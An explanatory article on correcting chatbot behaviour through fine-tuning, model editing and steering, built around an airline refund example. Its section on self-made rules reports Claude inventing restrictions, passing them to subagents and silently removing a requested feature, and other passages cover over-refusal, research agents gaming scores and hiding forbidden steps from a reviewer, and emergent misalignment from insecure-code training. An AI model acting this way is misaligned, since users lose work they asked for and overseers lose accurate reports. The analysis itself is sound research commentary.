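Checking all 3,160 pairs by hand would take more than 50 hours at a minute each. The airline can reduce the work by sorting its rules by subject. Suppose ten are general rules about matters such as tone and length, and the other 70 fall into seven subjects with ten rules each. The airline would compare the general rules with one another and with all the other rules (45 + 700 pairs), but compare the remaining rules only within their own subject (315 pairs). That makes 1,060 pairs, about a third of the total. This method could miss conflicts between rules on different subjects, such as refunds and pets,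 which both apply when a customer asks for a refund of the fee for a dog that didn't fly.

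## Training a correction into the model

A rule in the weights takes up no room in the system prompt and is present in every product that uses the model. The airline might therefore want to move its refund rule out of a crowded prompt and into the model. It can do so if it runs its own copy of an open model, or if its supplier offers fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a customer's own examples. Undoing the change is harder than deleting a sentence from the prompt, because the airline would have to go back to the old weights and lose everything else the model learned in the same round of training.

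### From examples to new weights

Staff first search the chat logs for customers who asked for a refund after flying. They keep both the conversations the chatbot handled well and the ones it got wrong. They set some aside for testing, and for each of the others they write the reply the chatbot should have given.

The training algorithm goes through these replies token by token. At each position it takes the probability that the model gave to the token the staff wrote, and computes

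loss = −ln P(desired token | all the text before it; weights).

If the model gives "Unfortunately" a probability of 0.3 as the first word, the loss for that word is 1.20. At a probability of 0.6 it would be 0.51. The algorithm adds up the losses over the whole reply and calculates how sensitive the total is to each weight. These sensitivities, one number per weight, form the gradient. The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the algorithm moves the weights a small step the opposite way and goes on to the next examples.

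Writing hundreds of replies by hand is slow and may not be necessary. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten common faults in small open models. Against sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Across all ten faults, 74% of the methods drew on text the model had written, and larger training sets did not improve the scores. The experiment banned copying from a stronger model, which pushed the agents towards using the model's own text, but this approach evidently can work. The airline could give its model a long prompt of refund instructions, keep the correct replies, and train the model to write the same replies without the instructions.

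The airline could also write a scoring rule and train the model on it with reinforcement learning. Suppose a reply loses a point for promising a refund after travel and otherwise scores zero. A model can get a perfect score by never discussing refunds, even with customers who are owed one, so the rule also has to give credit for confirming those refunds. If the scorer gives higher scores to replies with some irrelevant feature, training will make that feature more common too, as happened with mentions of goblins when OpenAI rewarded a playful style.

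### Why a correction spreads

The same weights produce every reply, so a step that improves one reply changes others. For a small step, a simple formula gives the size of the change. Call the gradient for one case g(x) and the gradient for another case g(y). Training on case x subtracts η × g(x) from the weights, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The loss on case y then changes by about

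−η × g(x) · g(y),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum measures how far the gradients overlap. It is large and positive if both cases call for similar changes to the same weights, and negative if they call for opposite changes.

In a model with only two weights, the gradient might be (3, 4) for a customer who wants money back after flying and (4, 3) for the same request in different words. The overlap is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so with a learning rate of η = 0.01, one training step on the original request lowers the loss on the reworded one by 0.24. This makes the desired reply to the reworded request about 1.27 times as likely (e^0.24), even though the staff never wrote an example for that wording.

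Other cases turn out worse. The last column of the table shows the result when the airline trains on the original request and a cancelled flight in the same step, which adds their gradients to give (−1, 5).

| Case | Gradient | Change in loss after training on the first case alone | After training on the first and third cases together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund after flying | (3, 4) | −0.25 | −0.17 |
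| The same request, reworded | (4, 3) | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| Refund for a flight the airline cancelled | (−4, 1) | +0.08 | −0.09 |
| Question about baggage | (4, −3) | 0 | +0.19 |

Training only on refusals makes the chatbot slightly worse at confirming refunds that are due. Adding the cancelled flight to the training data fixes this problem but damages the answer about baggage, which the original training did not affect. With two weights, no step can improve both refund cases without affecting baggage. In a real model with billions of weights, such a step is much more likely to exist, but nothing steers training toward it unless the data includes questions about baggage.

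The formula holds only for one small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many, and the gradients change along the way. The formula explains why corrections spread and why the choice of examples matters, but a developer still has to test the finished model to find out which behaviours the correction changed.

### Corrections that are too narrow or too broad

If all the airline's examples are worded alike, the model may learn to refuse only requests with that wording. If they all end in a refusal, it may learn to refuse anything that mentions money and a flight. The made-up figures below show how a developer could tell these errors apart.

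| Training examples | Promises a refund after travel, familiar wording | The same, new wording | Refuses a refund that is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 300 similar refusals | 0.5% | 12% | 4% |
| 300 varied refusals | 0.5% | 1% | 15% |
| 200 varied refusals and 100 refunds granted | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The three training sets look equally good if you read only the first column of results. If the airline therefore chose the varied refusals, it would wrongly turn away 300 of every 2,000 customers who asked for a refund after it cancelled their flight, compared with 20 before the correction.

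Chen and colleagues found evidence of corrections that are too narrow. Their agents normally had to improve a model's scores on three to five tests of the same fault. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Similarly, the airline might train its model on examples from its website chat and find that the model still makes promises to customers who write by email.

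Over-refusal is a model's refusal of an acceptable request because it resembles a prohibited one. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, made over-refusal a standard measurement. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, and 200 unsafe prompts written as contrasts to the safe ones. A developer needs both sets, because a model could score perfectly on the safe prompts by always answering, or on the unsafe prompts by always refusing. Gradient updates from training on violent requests also affect the Python question because both contain "kill", and only training on contrasting examples teaches the model to separate them.

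Over-refusal is now much rarer, though it can persist on particular subjects. Anthropic reported very low rates of it for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, along with some regressions on suicide and self-harm. A low overall rate can hide such a problem. If a model refuses 0.2% of acceptable test prompts, and 1% of those prompts concern one sensitive subject, the model could be refusing 10% of the prompts on that subject, which would be half of all its refusals.

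Users also run into refusals that retraining the model would not fix. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 distinguishes harmless requests that a classifier blocks from requests that the model itself declines. Training the model to refuse less will help little if the classifier causes most of the complaints.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model to write a certain kind of computer code can change how it answers questions about other things, which is more surprising than overlap between similar requests. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found this effect, now known as emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general prompts.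 The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open coding model from the Qwen family.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code does not cause it by itself. Training on insecure code in conversations that presented it as educational did not produce the effect either, so the vulnerabilities alone cannot be the cause. The two insecure-code datasets differ in what the replies imply about the assistant, which either slips a flaw into the work of someone who trusts it or supplies what the user needs for a lesson.

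*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes in its subtitle that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. If all narrow fine-tuning did this, the educational examples should have had the same effect. Any erosion must therefore depend on the kind of behaviour the examples show.

A follow-up, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), links the effect to how narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations. The fine-tuning shifted activations in a similar direction on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, with moderate to high overlap between the two shifts. The damage was broad, but much worse on some test questions than on others. The model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict, to some degree, how badly it would answer that question afterwards. If this holds up, developers could use it to choose which questions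 to test first.

The same researchers varied the learning schedule, which controls the size of the training steps over time, to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broad damage. They found no strong example. This suggests that developers should look for a remedy in the training data rather than the training settings.

The educational control suggests one such remedy, which researchers have since developed into a technique called inoculation prompting. The training prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour, and the developer removes that request when the model goes into use. The request can then account for the behaviour during training, so the model learns less about how to behave without it. Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiments fit this explanation, since a model that learned the habit under the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt showed it mostly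 under that prompt.

Filtering the data is less dependable. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They then had it write sequences of numbers and removed every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. The effect depends on the two models sharing the same base or having closely matched ones, so it does not make every reused dataset suspect, but it is a reason for caution when a developer trains a model on its predecessor's answers and relies on a list of forbidden words to clean them.

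All these experiments used examples that were harmful by design, unlike the airline's polite explanations of its refund terms. But a company can train a model on harmful examples without noticing. If the airline copied replies from agents who had turned away customers with valid claims, the model would be trained on examples of an assistant misleading people for the company's benefit. Those replies would be more like the insecure code than explanations of a strict refund policy are.

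### Training on rules and training on reasons

If a model learns something general from each example, a developer has to decide what the examples should convey. OpenAI's published methods mostly start from explicit rules. Under one of them, rule-based rewards, which the company described in 2024, developers write short statements that are true or false of a reply, such as that it contains an apology or passes judgement on the user. A language model checks each statement, and the training software adds the weighted results to the ordinary score for helpfulness:

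total reward = helpfulness + w₁ × statement₁ + w₂ × statement₂ + …

At the airline, a reply that promises a late refund might score 2.0 for helpfulness, because customers like it, but lose 3.0 for the promise, totalling −1.0. A reply that explains the terms might score 1.2 and gain 0.5 for linking to them, totalling 1.7. Training would favour the explanation. As with Anthropic's classifiers, changing the policy requires retraining but no new human ratings.

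Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced later that year, teaches the model the text of the policy. With the policy in its prompt, a model reasons about which parts apply to a request and then answers it. Another model grades the results. Developers train on the best ones with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model has to learn to recall it. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the grader still has access to the policy. OpenAI reported that this made models refuse more harmful requests and fewer acceptable ones, whereas cruder corrections usually improve one at the expense of the other.

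OpenAI states the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec. The document contains firm rules, but also defaults that developers and users may change, and much advice that takes judgement to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore differ in emphasis.

Anthropic's emphasis is clearest in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, which is separate from the constitutions behind its classifiers. It explains at length why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways, and generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It also warns that training Claude to follow a narrow rule might affect its behaviour more broadly. For example, if Claude were trained to recommend professional help whenever someone raised an emotional topic, even where this did the person no good, it might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping the person, including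 in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

The controls in the insecure-code experiment give this warning limited support. They show that training on similar outputs can generalise very differently depending on what the outputs imply about the assistant. But the insecure-code models learned to deceive people who trusted them, whereas an unnecessary recommendation to see a therapist is a mild fault. Whether many such mild faults add up to a bad general trait is an empirical question, and Anthropic presents it as a risk.

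Anthropic grants that rules let people know in advance what to expect, make violations easier to identify, and are harder to argue a model out of. The constitution therefore includes a short list of absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake could be catastrophic. The refund rule is far less serious, but the first two advantages apply to it as well. The airline's lawyers need to know beforehand what the chatbot will promise, and two employees who read a transcript would nearly always agree on whether the chatbot broke the rule. They would agree much less often on whether it had treated an angry customer fairly.

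The standard the developer trains towards is predictable in this sense, but the trained model still produces each reply from probabilities, and a request unlike any of the training examples can lead it to break even a clear rule. Teaching the model reasons may help more with such requests. A model that has learned only to refuse refunds on used tickets has no guidance when a customer asks for a voucher "as a gesture of goodwill" after flying. If it has also learned that customers make plans based on its answer, and that the airline may have to honour that answer, it has some basis for not offering the voucher. The airline could reasonably train the refund decision as a rule and most other behaviour with reasons, and leave the payment itself to code.

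### How well targeted training works

Chen and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that developers can train away a chosen fault. They targeted ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, unsupported claims, social bias, privacy violations and overconfident answers. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature and the other agents' results, wrote a training program, and had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the model. A separate program then scored the result.

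The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model passed 60% of a test before training and 80% afterwards, the method had achieved (80 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 50% of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the tests for each fault with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when the results are uneven. Results of 50%, 50% and 2% on three tests have an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of only 17%. If any test showed no improvement, the whole score was zero.

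For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents never saw. If the methods had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would improve by chance about once in a thousand times (1/2¹⁰). The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool that holds simulated conversations of one, three or five turns with a model to draw out bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison, and the methods also improved models up to 4.7 times as large.

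A behaviour described as "mitigated" can persist, however. In two runs on sycophancy with all their usual resources, the agents closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. Methods with similar scores can also generalise differently. When the researchers required more original methods, the winning one matched or beat the others on the tests the agents were optimising, but in the audits it did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

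The agents also outperformed 28 researchers with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On the seven faults those researchers addressed, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would still be about 5 points above the average. A developer who trains twenty versions of a correction and keeps the highest scorer will overestimate how well it works for the same reason, though by less.

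The checks for side effects were useful but fairly coarse. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues tested each model on college-level knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. If training lowered a model's score on a 500-question test from 80% to 73%, the method would still pass, because the two intervals would just overlap. They acknowledge that their methods may also have harmed abilities they did not measure.

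This check would also miss a model that had become too cautious, since such a model could refuse many reasonable requests and still do well at mathematics. For larger models, the researchers added checks to reject methods that increased over-refusal or made the model more aware of being tested. They also had the agents address all ten faults together, because correcting one fault can make another worse.

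The most ambitious trial used these stricter checks. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The real gap may be larger than seven points, because Sonnet 5 spent those 60 hours optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the score, an advantage the released model did not have.

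The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, an agent imitated a test's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts was included in the reported results, though the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

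Errors that nobody intends are harder to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing results with critical mistakes that both people and agents overlook, leaving developers confident in a model that is not safe. Its argument mainly concerns questions that have no clear test of success. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests already measured, and they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training. Their results are encouraging for a fault like a refund promise, which staff can define and count, but are much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has thought to measure.

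### Rules that Claude made for itself

In late November 2026, users complained that Claude was quietly undermining their work, and *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) collected several examples. Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder, wrote that Claude sabotaged machine-learning research "at every stage". Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper, wrote that Claude had silently added rules to ignore customers' preferences about skin tone and had spoiled a system for estimating their IQ.

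On 27 November, Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks." Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) describes the model keeping such rules after they no longer serve the user's request.

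This is plausible because a rule that an agent writes into its notes becomes part of the text from which it predicts everything that follows. Hours later, the rule may look much like an instruction from the user, especially if the reason for it is no longer in that text. RBC-Ukraine, citing a TechCrunch report, said Kozloski published logs that he said showed Claude inventing an ethical rule and passing it on through subagents, the helper agents to which it gives parts of a task. If a subagent receives only the rule, nothing in its input shows that the user never asked for it.

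According to Kozloski, Claude agreed to add the feature, then removed it without saying so. The silence is a fault whatever one thinks of the product, because a user who believes the work is complete cannot correct it or take it elsewhere. An open refusal would have been easy to defend, since many people would object to the feature.

Users had some reason to suspect a deliberate restriction. For two days in June 2026, invisible checks had limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, and some of the screenshots circulating in November came from that model's outdated system card. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that those checks affected about 0.03% of traffic. Arbus also confirmed that Anthropic had trained Fable 5.2 to be worse at certain AI research skills. One was writing kernels, the low-level programs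 that run calculations on AI chips. He rated the model roughly level with Opus 5.5 at this skill.

Anthropic intended this restriction not to affect ordinary programming or conventional machine-learning research. But because the correction is trained into the weights and kernel work has much in common with other programming, gradient overlap gives some reason to expect side effects on related tasks. A user who gets poor code on such a task cannot tell whether the cause is the restriction, a rule the model formed itself or an ordinary mistake.

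The available evidence does not show which of these explains the complaints. Anthropic saw overcaution in its own work and in Opus 5.5, which did not have the latest training changes, so those changes cannot be the only cause, though they may have made it worse. The same Russian article cites figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. In 6–13% of sessions in programming tests, Mythos 5.2 left work unfinished that it could have done, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. The article treats this as a separate reliability problem. A model can stop early without following a rule it made for itself, but users would see unfinished work in either case.

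Claude's explanations are of little use here. Schirano complained that Claude would admit to a mistake without explaining it. Breunig objected, according to RBC-Ukraine, that questioning the model proves nothing, because it nearly always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right. A better test would be to run the same long task twice from the same point, once with the self-made rule in the notes and once without it, and compare the behaviour.

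Anthropic trains Claude to rely on judgement more than on strict rules, but in this episode Claude apparently wrote strict rules for itself and applied them too rigidly. Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to review its rules and remove those it no longer needs, and is working on a correction for future models. However, a model that learns from this correction to drop rules more readily during long tasks might also drop some of the user's rules, unless the training examples make clear who set each rule.

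## Editing or steering the model's internals

In fine-tuning, the training algorithm chooses which weights to change. If the airline runs its own copy of an open model, it can also try to change the internals directly. Model editing changes selected weights by a calculated amount and is meant to alter one fact or behaviour. Steering leaves the weights as they are and adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. Either method would suit a per-case rule very well if whatever makes the model promise refunds were separate from the rest of its internals.

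### Why a behaviour has no place of its own

A model's activations for one token form a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to those numbers. Researchers picture the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Under a widely used hypothesis, each concept the model represents, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in that space, so a sentence about refunds moves the point in the refund direction.

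A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and models appear to represent far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the features' directions overlap, which causes little trouble as long as only a few features are active at a time. In a tiny model with two numbers per token and three features, for example, the three directions can't all be perpendicular to each other, so at least two must overlap.

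| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 1 | 0 |
| Baggage | 0 | 1 |
| Dates | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The refunds and dates features both use the first number, and the dates feature also uses the second. If a developer sets the first number to zero to stop the model from talking about refunds, the representation of a sentence about dates is reduced to (0, 0.8). Its strength along the dates direction falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of what it was.

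A model uses the same weights for every subject, and a single behaviour depends on many of them. To refuse a late refund, the model has to recognise the request, connect it with the flight the customer has taken, apply the policy and word the refusal, and many components contribute to each step. Transluce, for instance, repaired the error about 9.11 and 9.9 by suppressing activity that the model presumably needs for questions about dates or Bible verses.

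Sparse autoencoders are one way to look for features in this tangle. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that developers train on activations collected from the model. It rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of directions,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where n is much larger than the number of dimensions. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but penalises using many directions at once, so most of the strengths a₁ to aₙ are zero for any given token. A language model then labels each direction after reading the texts that activate it most. If one of the labels is "refunds", a developer can watch that direction's strength or try to change it. But nobody has a list of the true features to check the results against. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, add that the automatic labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. "Mentions of money" would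 be a likelier label than "promises the company cannot keep".

### Rewriting a fact with ROME and MEMIT

The best-known editing methods date from 2022 and change facts rather than rules. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The airline's model might have learned that the Flex fare (subject) is refundable for (relation) 30 days (object), and the airline might now want to change the object to 14 days.

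The developer first uses a method called causal tracing to look for where the model recalls the fact. The model answers a prompt normally while software records its activations. It then answers again with the prompt's subject scrambled, which makes the answer wrong. The software restores the recorded activations one at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. In the models Meng and colleagues tested, the decisive activations were mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They came from the MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately.

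ROME then treats one weight matrix W in such a block as a lookup table that turns a key into a value. The key k\* is the matrix's input when the model has just read "Flex fare". An optimisation finds a value v\* that would make the model answer "14 days". As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out, the last step is to add a matrix Δ to the weights so that

(W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*.

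The simplest matrix that does this is

Δ = (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*).

When the input is k\*, Δ adds the difference between the value the developer wants and the value the matrix gives now. Δ is called a rank-one matrix because it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, 2,000 numbers describe the edit, but it can change all million weights a little.

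Other keys receive part of the correction too. For another key k,

Δk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀk) / (k\*ᵀk\*).

If "Basic fare" produces a key of the same length whose cosine with k\* is 0.3, its value moves by 30% of the correction meant for the Flex fare. ROME reduces this problem by using statistics about keys from ordinary text, so that the values for common keys change less. It can't make the change zero for every other key, because there are far more possible keys than dimensions.

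MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), makes many edits together and divides the work among several layers. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), the change to one layer is

Δ = (M − WK) Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

K holds all the new keys, M holds the values they should produce, and C summarises the keys already in use. A larger C means a smaller change to the weights. For a single weight, with a key of 1 and a gap of 2 between the desired and current values, the change is Δ = 2 / (C + 1), which is 1 if C is 1 and 0.2 if C is 9. MEMIT therefore gives up some accuracy on the new facts to protect the old ones.

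Both methods did well in their developers' tests. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-J every new fact but made it answer nearly 90% of questions about similar subjects incorrectly. ROME's edits carried over to new wordings and mostly didn't change answers about similar subjects. MEMIT handled about 100 times as many edits as other methods, though its developers acknowledged that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" needed separate edits.

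### What edits miss and what they damage

If the Flex fare is refundable for 14 days, a customer who bought one 20 days ago can't get her money back. Someone who learns the new period would usually work that out. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing a fact in a model also produces the changes that follow from it, which they call ripple effects. Prominent editing methods often changed only the stated fact. Putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best results, which suggests that the models could draw the inferences when the prompt contained the fact.

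*RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that two-step questions were the hardest of Cohen and colleagues' categories, and that results got worse as the number of steps increased. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical generalisation, in which the model has to combine the edited fact with what it already knows, as the most challenging category.

A second difficulty is that tracing, the first step of the procedure, may not show where an edit will work best. Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best in the middle layers, which tracing had identified, and took this as evidence that they understood where the model stores facts. Hase and colleagues tested this one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that the strength of the tracing result at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. The two results are compatible, because middle layers may be good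 places to edit on average for reasons unrelated to where a particular fact is stored. Every layer adds to the same running list of activations, so an edit in one layer can override what another layer contributes. A successful edit therefore shows that the answer can be changed from that layer, but the answer may have originally come from elsewhere.

Repeated edits cause more serious damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes editing a set of 2,000 facts in GPT-J one after another. As the edits accumulated, the model increasingly gave wrong answers about neighbouring facts and lost earlier edits, until its abilities collapsed. With MEMIT, the model lost just over a third as many edited facts as with ROME, but it still deteriorated.

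A programming fault caused part of the collapse. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the most destructive single edits to inconsistencies in ROME's original code. With a corrected version, GPT-J kept its general performance through long sequences of edits, though each edit took hold slightly less reliably. The failures of an early method therefore do not always reflect the nature of language models. The correction does not solve the ripple problem or remove the overlap between keys.

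By 2026 researchers had better editing methods and much better ways of finding damage. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) proposes an addition to existing methods that limits how far an edit spreads to related knowledge, and reports that the edits remain as effective. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), however, concludes that even carefully targeted changes systematically degrade a model's core abilities, especially when developers make them in sequence. It allows that weight editing may still work under carefully controlled conditions.

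Editing one fact in a model can change unrelated behaviour, and a developer who checks only that fact and a few yes-or-no questions can miss the change. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model before and after a ROME edit involving Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard test, which measures how likely the model is to answer yes or no to set questions, showed almost no change. In longer answers, the edited model often ignored the question and drifted to the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. It described entertainers as political figures. It also endorsed dominance more often and was more willing to justify harm.

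One practical advantage of an edit over fine-tuning is that a developer who keeps Δ can subtract it to recover the old weights exactly, as long as nothing else has changed them. Even without Δ, a rank-one change has a recognisable structure, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

The airline could consider a model edit for the length of the refund period. Its main rule, "do not promise a refund after travel", is less suited to editing because it has no single subject whose object needs replacing. The rule is a condition on what the model should say, and it has to hold for every fare, route and wording.

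### Steering the model while it runs

Steering adds the same vector to the activations at a chosen layer each time the model computes a token:

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the original activation vector, v is a direction of length 1 and α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way. The usual way to find v is to collect responses that show a behaviour and responses that do not, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

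Suppose v makes the airline's chatbot firmer about refunds, and a second feature w, also of length 1, makes it colder towards customers. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.3, a push of α = 5 along v also moves the activations along w by

5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

If coldness normally varies between 0 and 2, that is a large change in the chatbot's manner. The developer could subtract the overlap and steer along v − 0.3w instead. This no longer moves the activations along w, but each unit of push now moves them only 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 along v, so the same firmness takes a push of about 5.5. The developer has to know that w exists to make this correction, and the corrected direction still overlaps with other features that nobody has listed.

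The calculation is exact only at the layer where the developer adds the vector. Later layers transform the result nonlinearly, so doubling the vector might not double its effect on the reply and may produce nonsense.

A steering vector also has no built-in condition, so if the airline leaves it switched on, it affects questions about baggage and cancelled flights as well as late refund requests. For the vector to work as a per-case rule, the airline's software must check each case before switching it on, perhaps by calling `refund_due`. But once the software has determined that no refund is due, it could add that fact to the prompt instead.

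### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* compared these options. Wu and colleagues tried to make two small Google models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, include each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers to unrelated instructions. Most methods that learn from examples had 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

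The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but one that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets zero. A model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore fails. The researchers also measured how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

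| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small change to the activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
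| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered best, and its lead was wider on the larger model. Its average score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger, while the score for ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, fell from 0.57 to 0.52. For every steering method, stronger steering made the answers follow the instruction less well.

The table also shows that a method can detect a concept well but steer poorly. A linear probe, a simple classifier of activations, was among the best methods for recognising a concept but among the worst for making the model produce it. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose better features from the sparse autoencoder, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. A direction in the activations can vary reliably with a concept without much influencing what the model writes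 next.

Sparse autoencoders may work better than these figures suggest. In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised method to select and label the features, and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. Much of the original weakness evidently came from the choice of features. But LoRA performed well below prompting in the original results, so the rebuttal doesn't give the airline a reason to prefer autoencoders to a prompt.

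*AxBench* is limited to small models from 2024 and to the task of adding a concept, which is easy to ask for in a prompt. The airline wants to remove a behaviour, which *AxBench* doesn't test. Steering might do relatively better at this, because a prompt that forbids a behaviour has to mention it and a vector does not.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are often used to suppress character traits. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Given only a description of the trait, software prompts the model to show it and then to avoid it, and takes the difference between the average activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three uses: monitoring how strongly a trait is present, subtracting the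 vector while the model runs, and adding it during fine-tuning.

The third use, called preventative steering, adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training so that the model learns less of that trait. Suppose the airline's training examples contain some flattery that its staff missed. If the airline adds the sycophancy vector while the model trains on them, the activations already lean towards flattery, so training changes the weights less to produce it. The airline then removes the vector before customers use the model. Inoculation prompting works on the same principle but uses an instruction instead of a vector.

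Earlier evaluations favoured preventative steering because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether it also left safety behaviour unchanged. They fine-tuned three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on examples of sycophancy or made-up facts, using steering vectors at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU scores moved by no more than 2.1 percentage points in any series, but with the vector for made-up facts, the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled on one standard test changed far more.

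| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled, no steering | Harmful requests fulfilled, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The intended effect was much smaller than this side effect, since the trait score for making things up stayed at 70% or more in all three models. The side effect was welcome, but perhaps only because the vector limited how much training on made-up facts weakened the models' refusals, as Tang and colleagues suggest.

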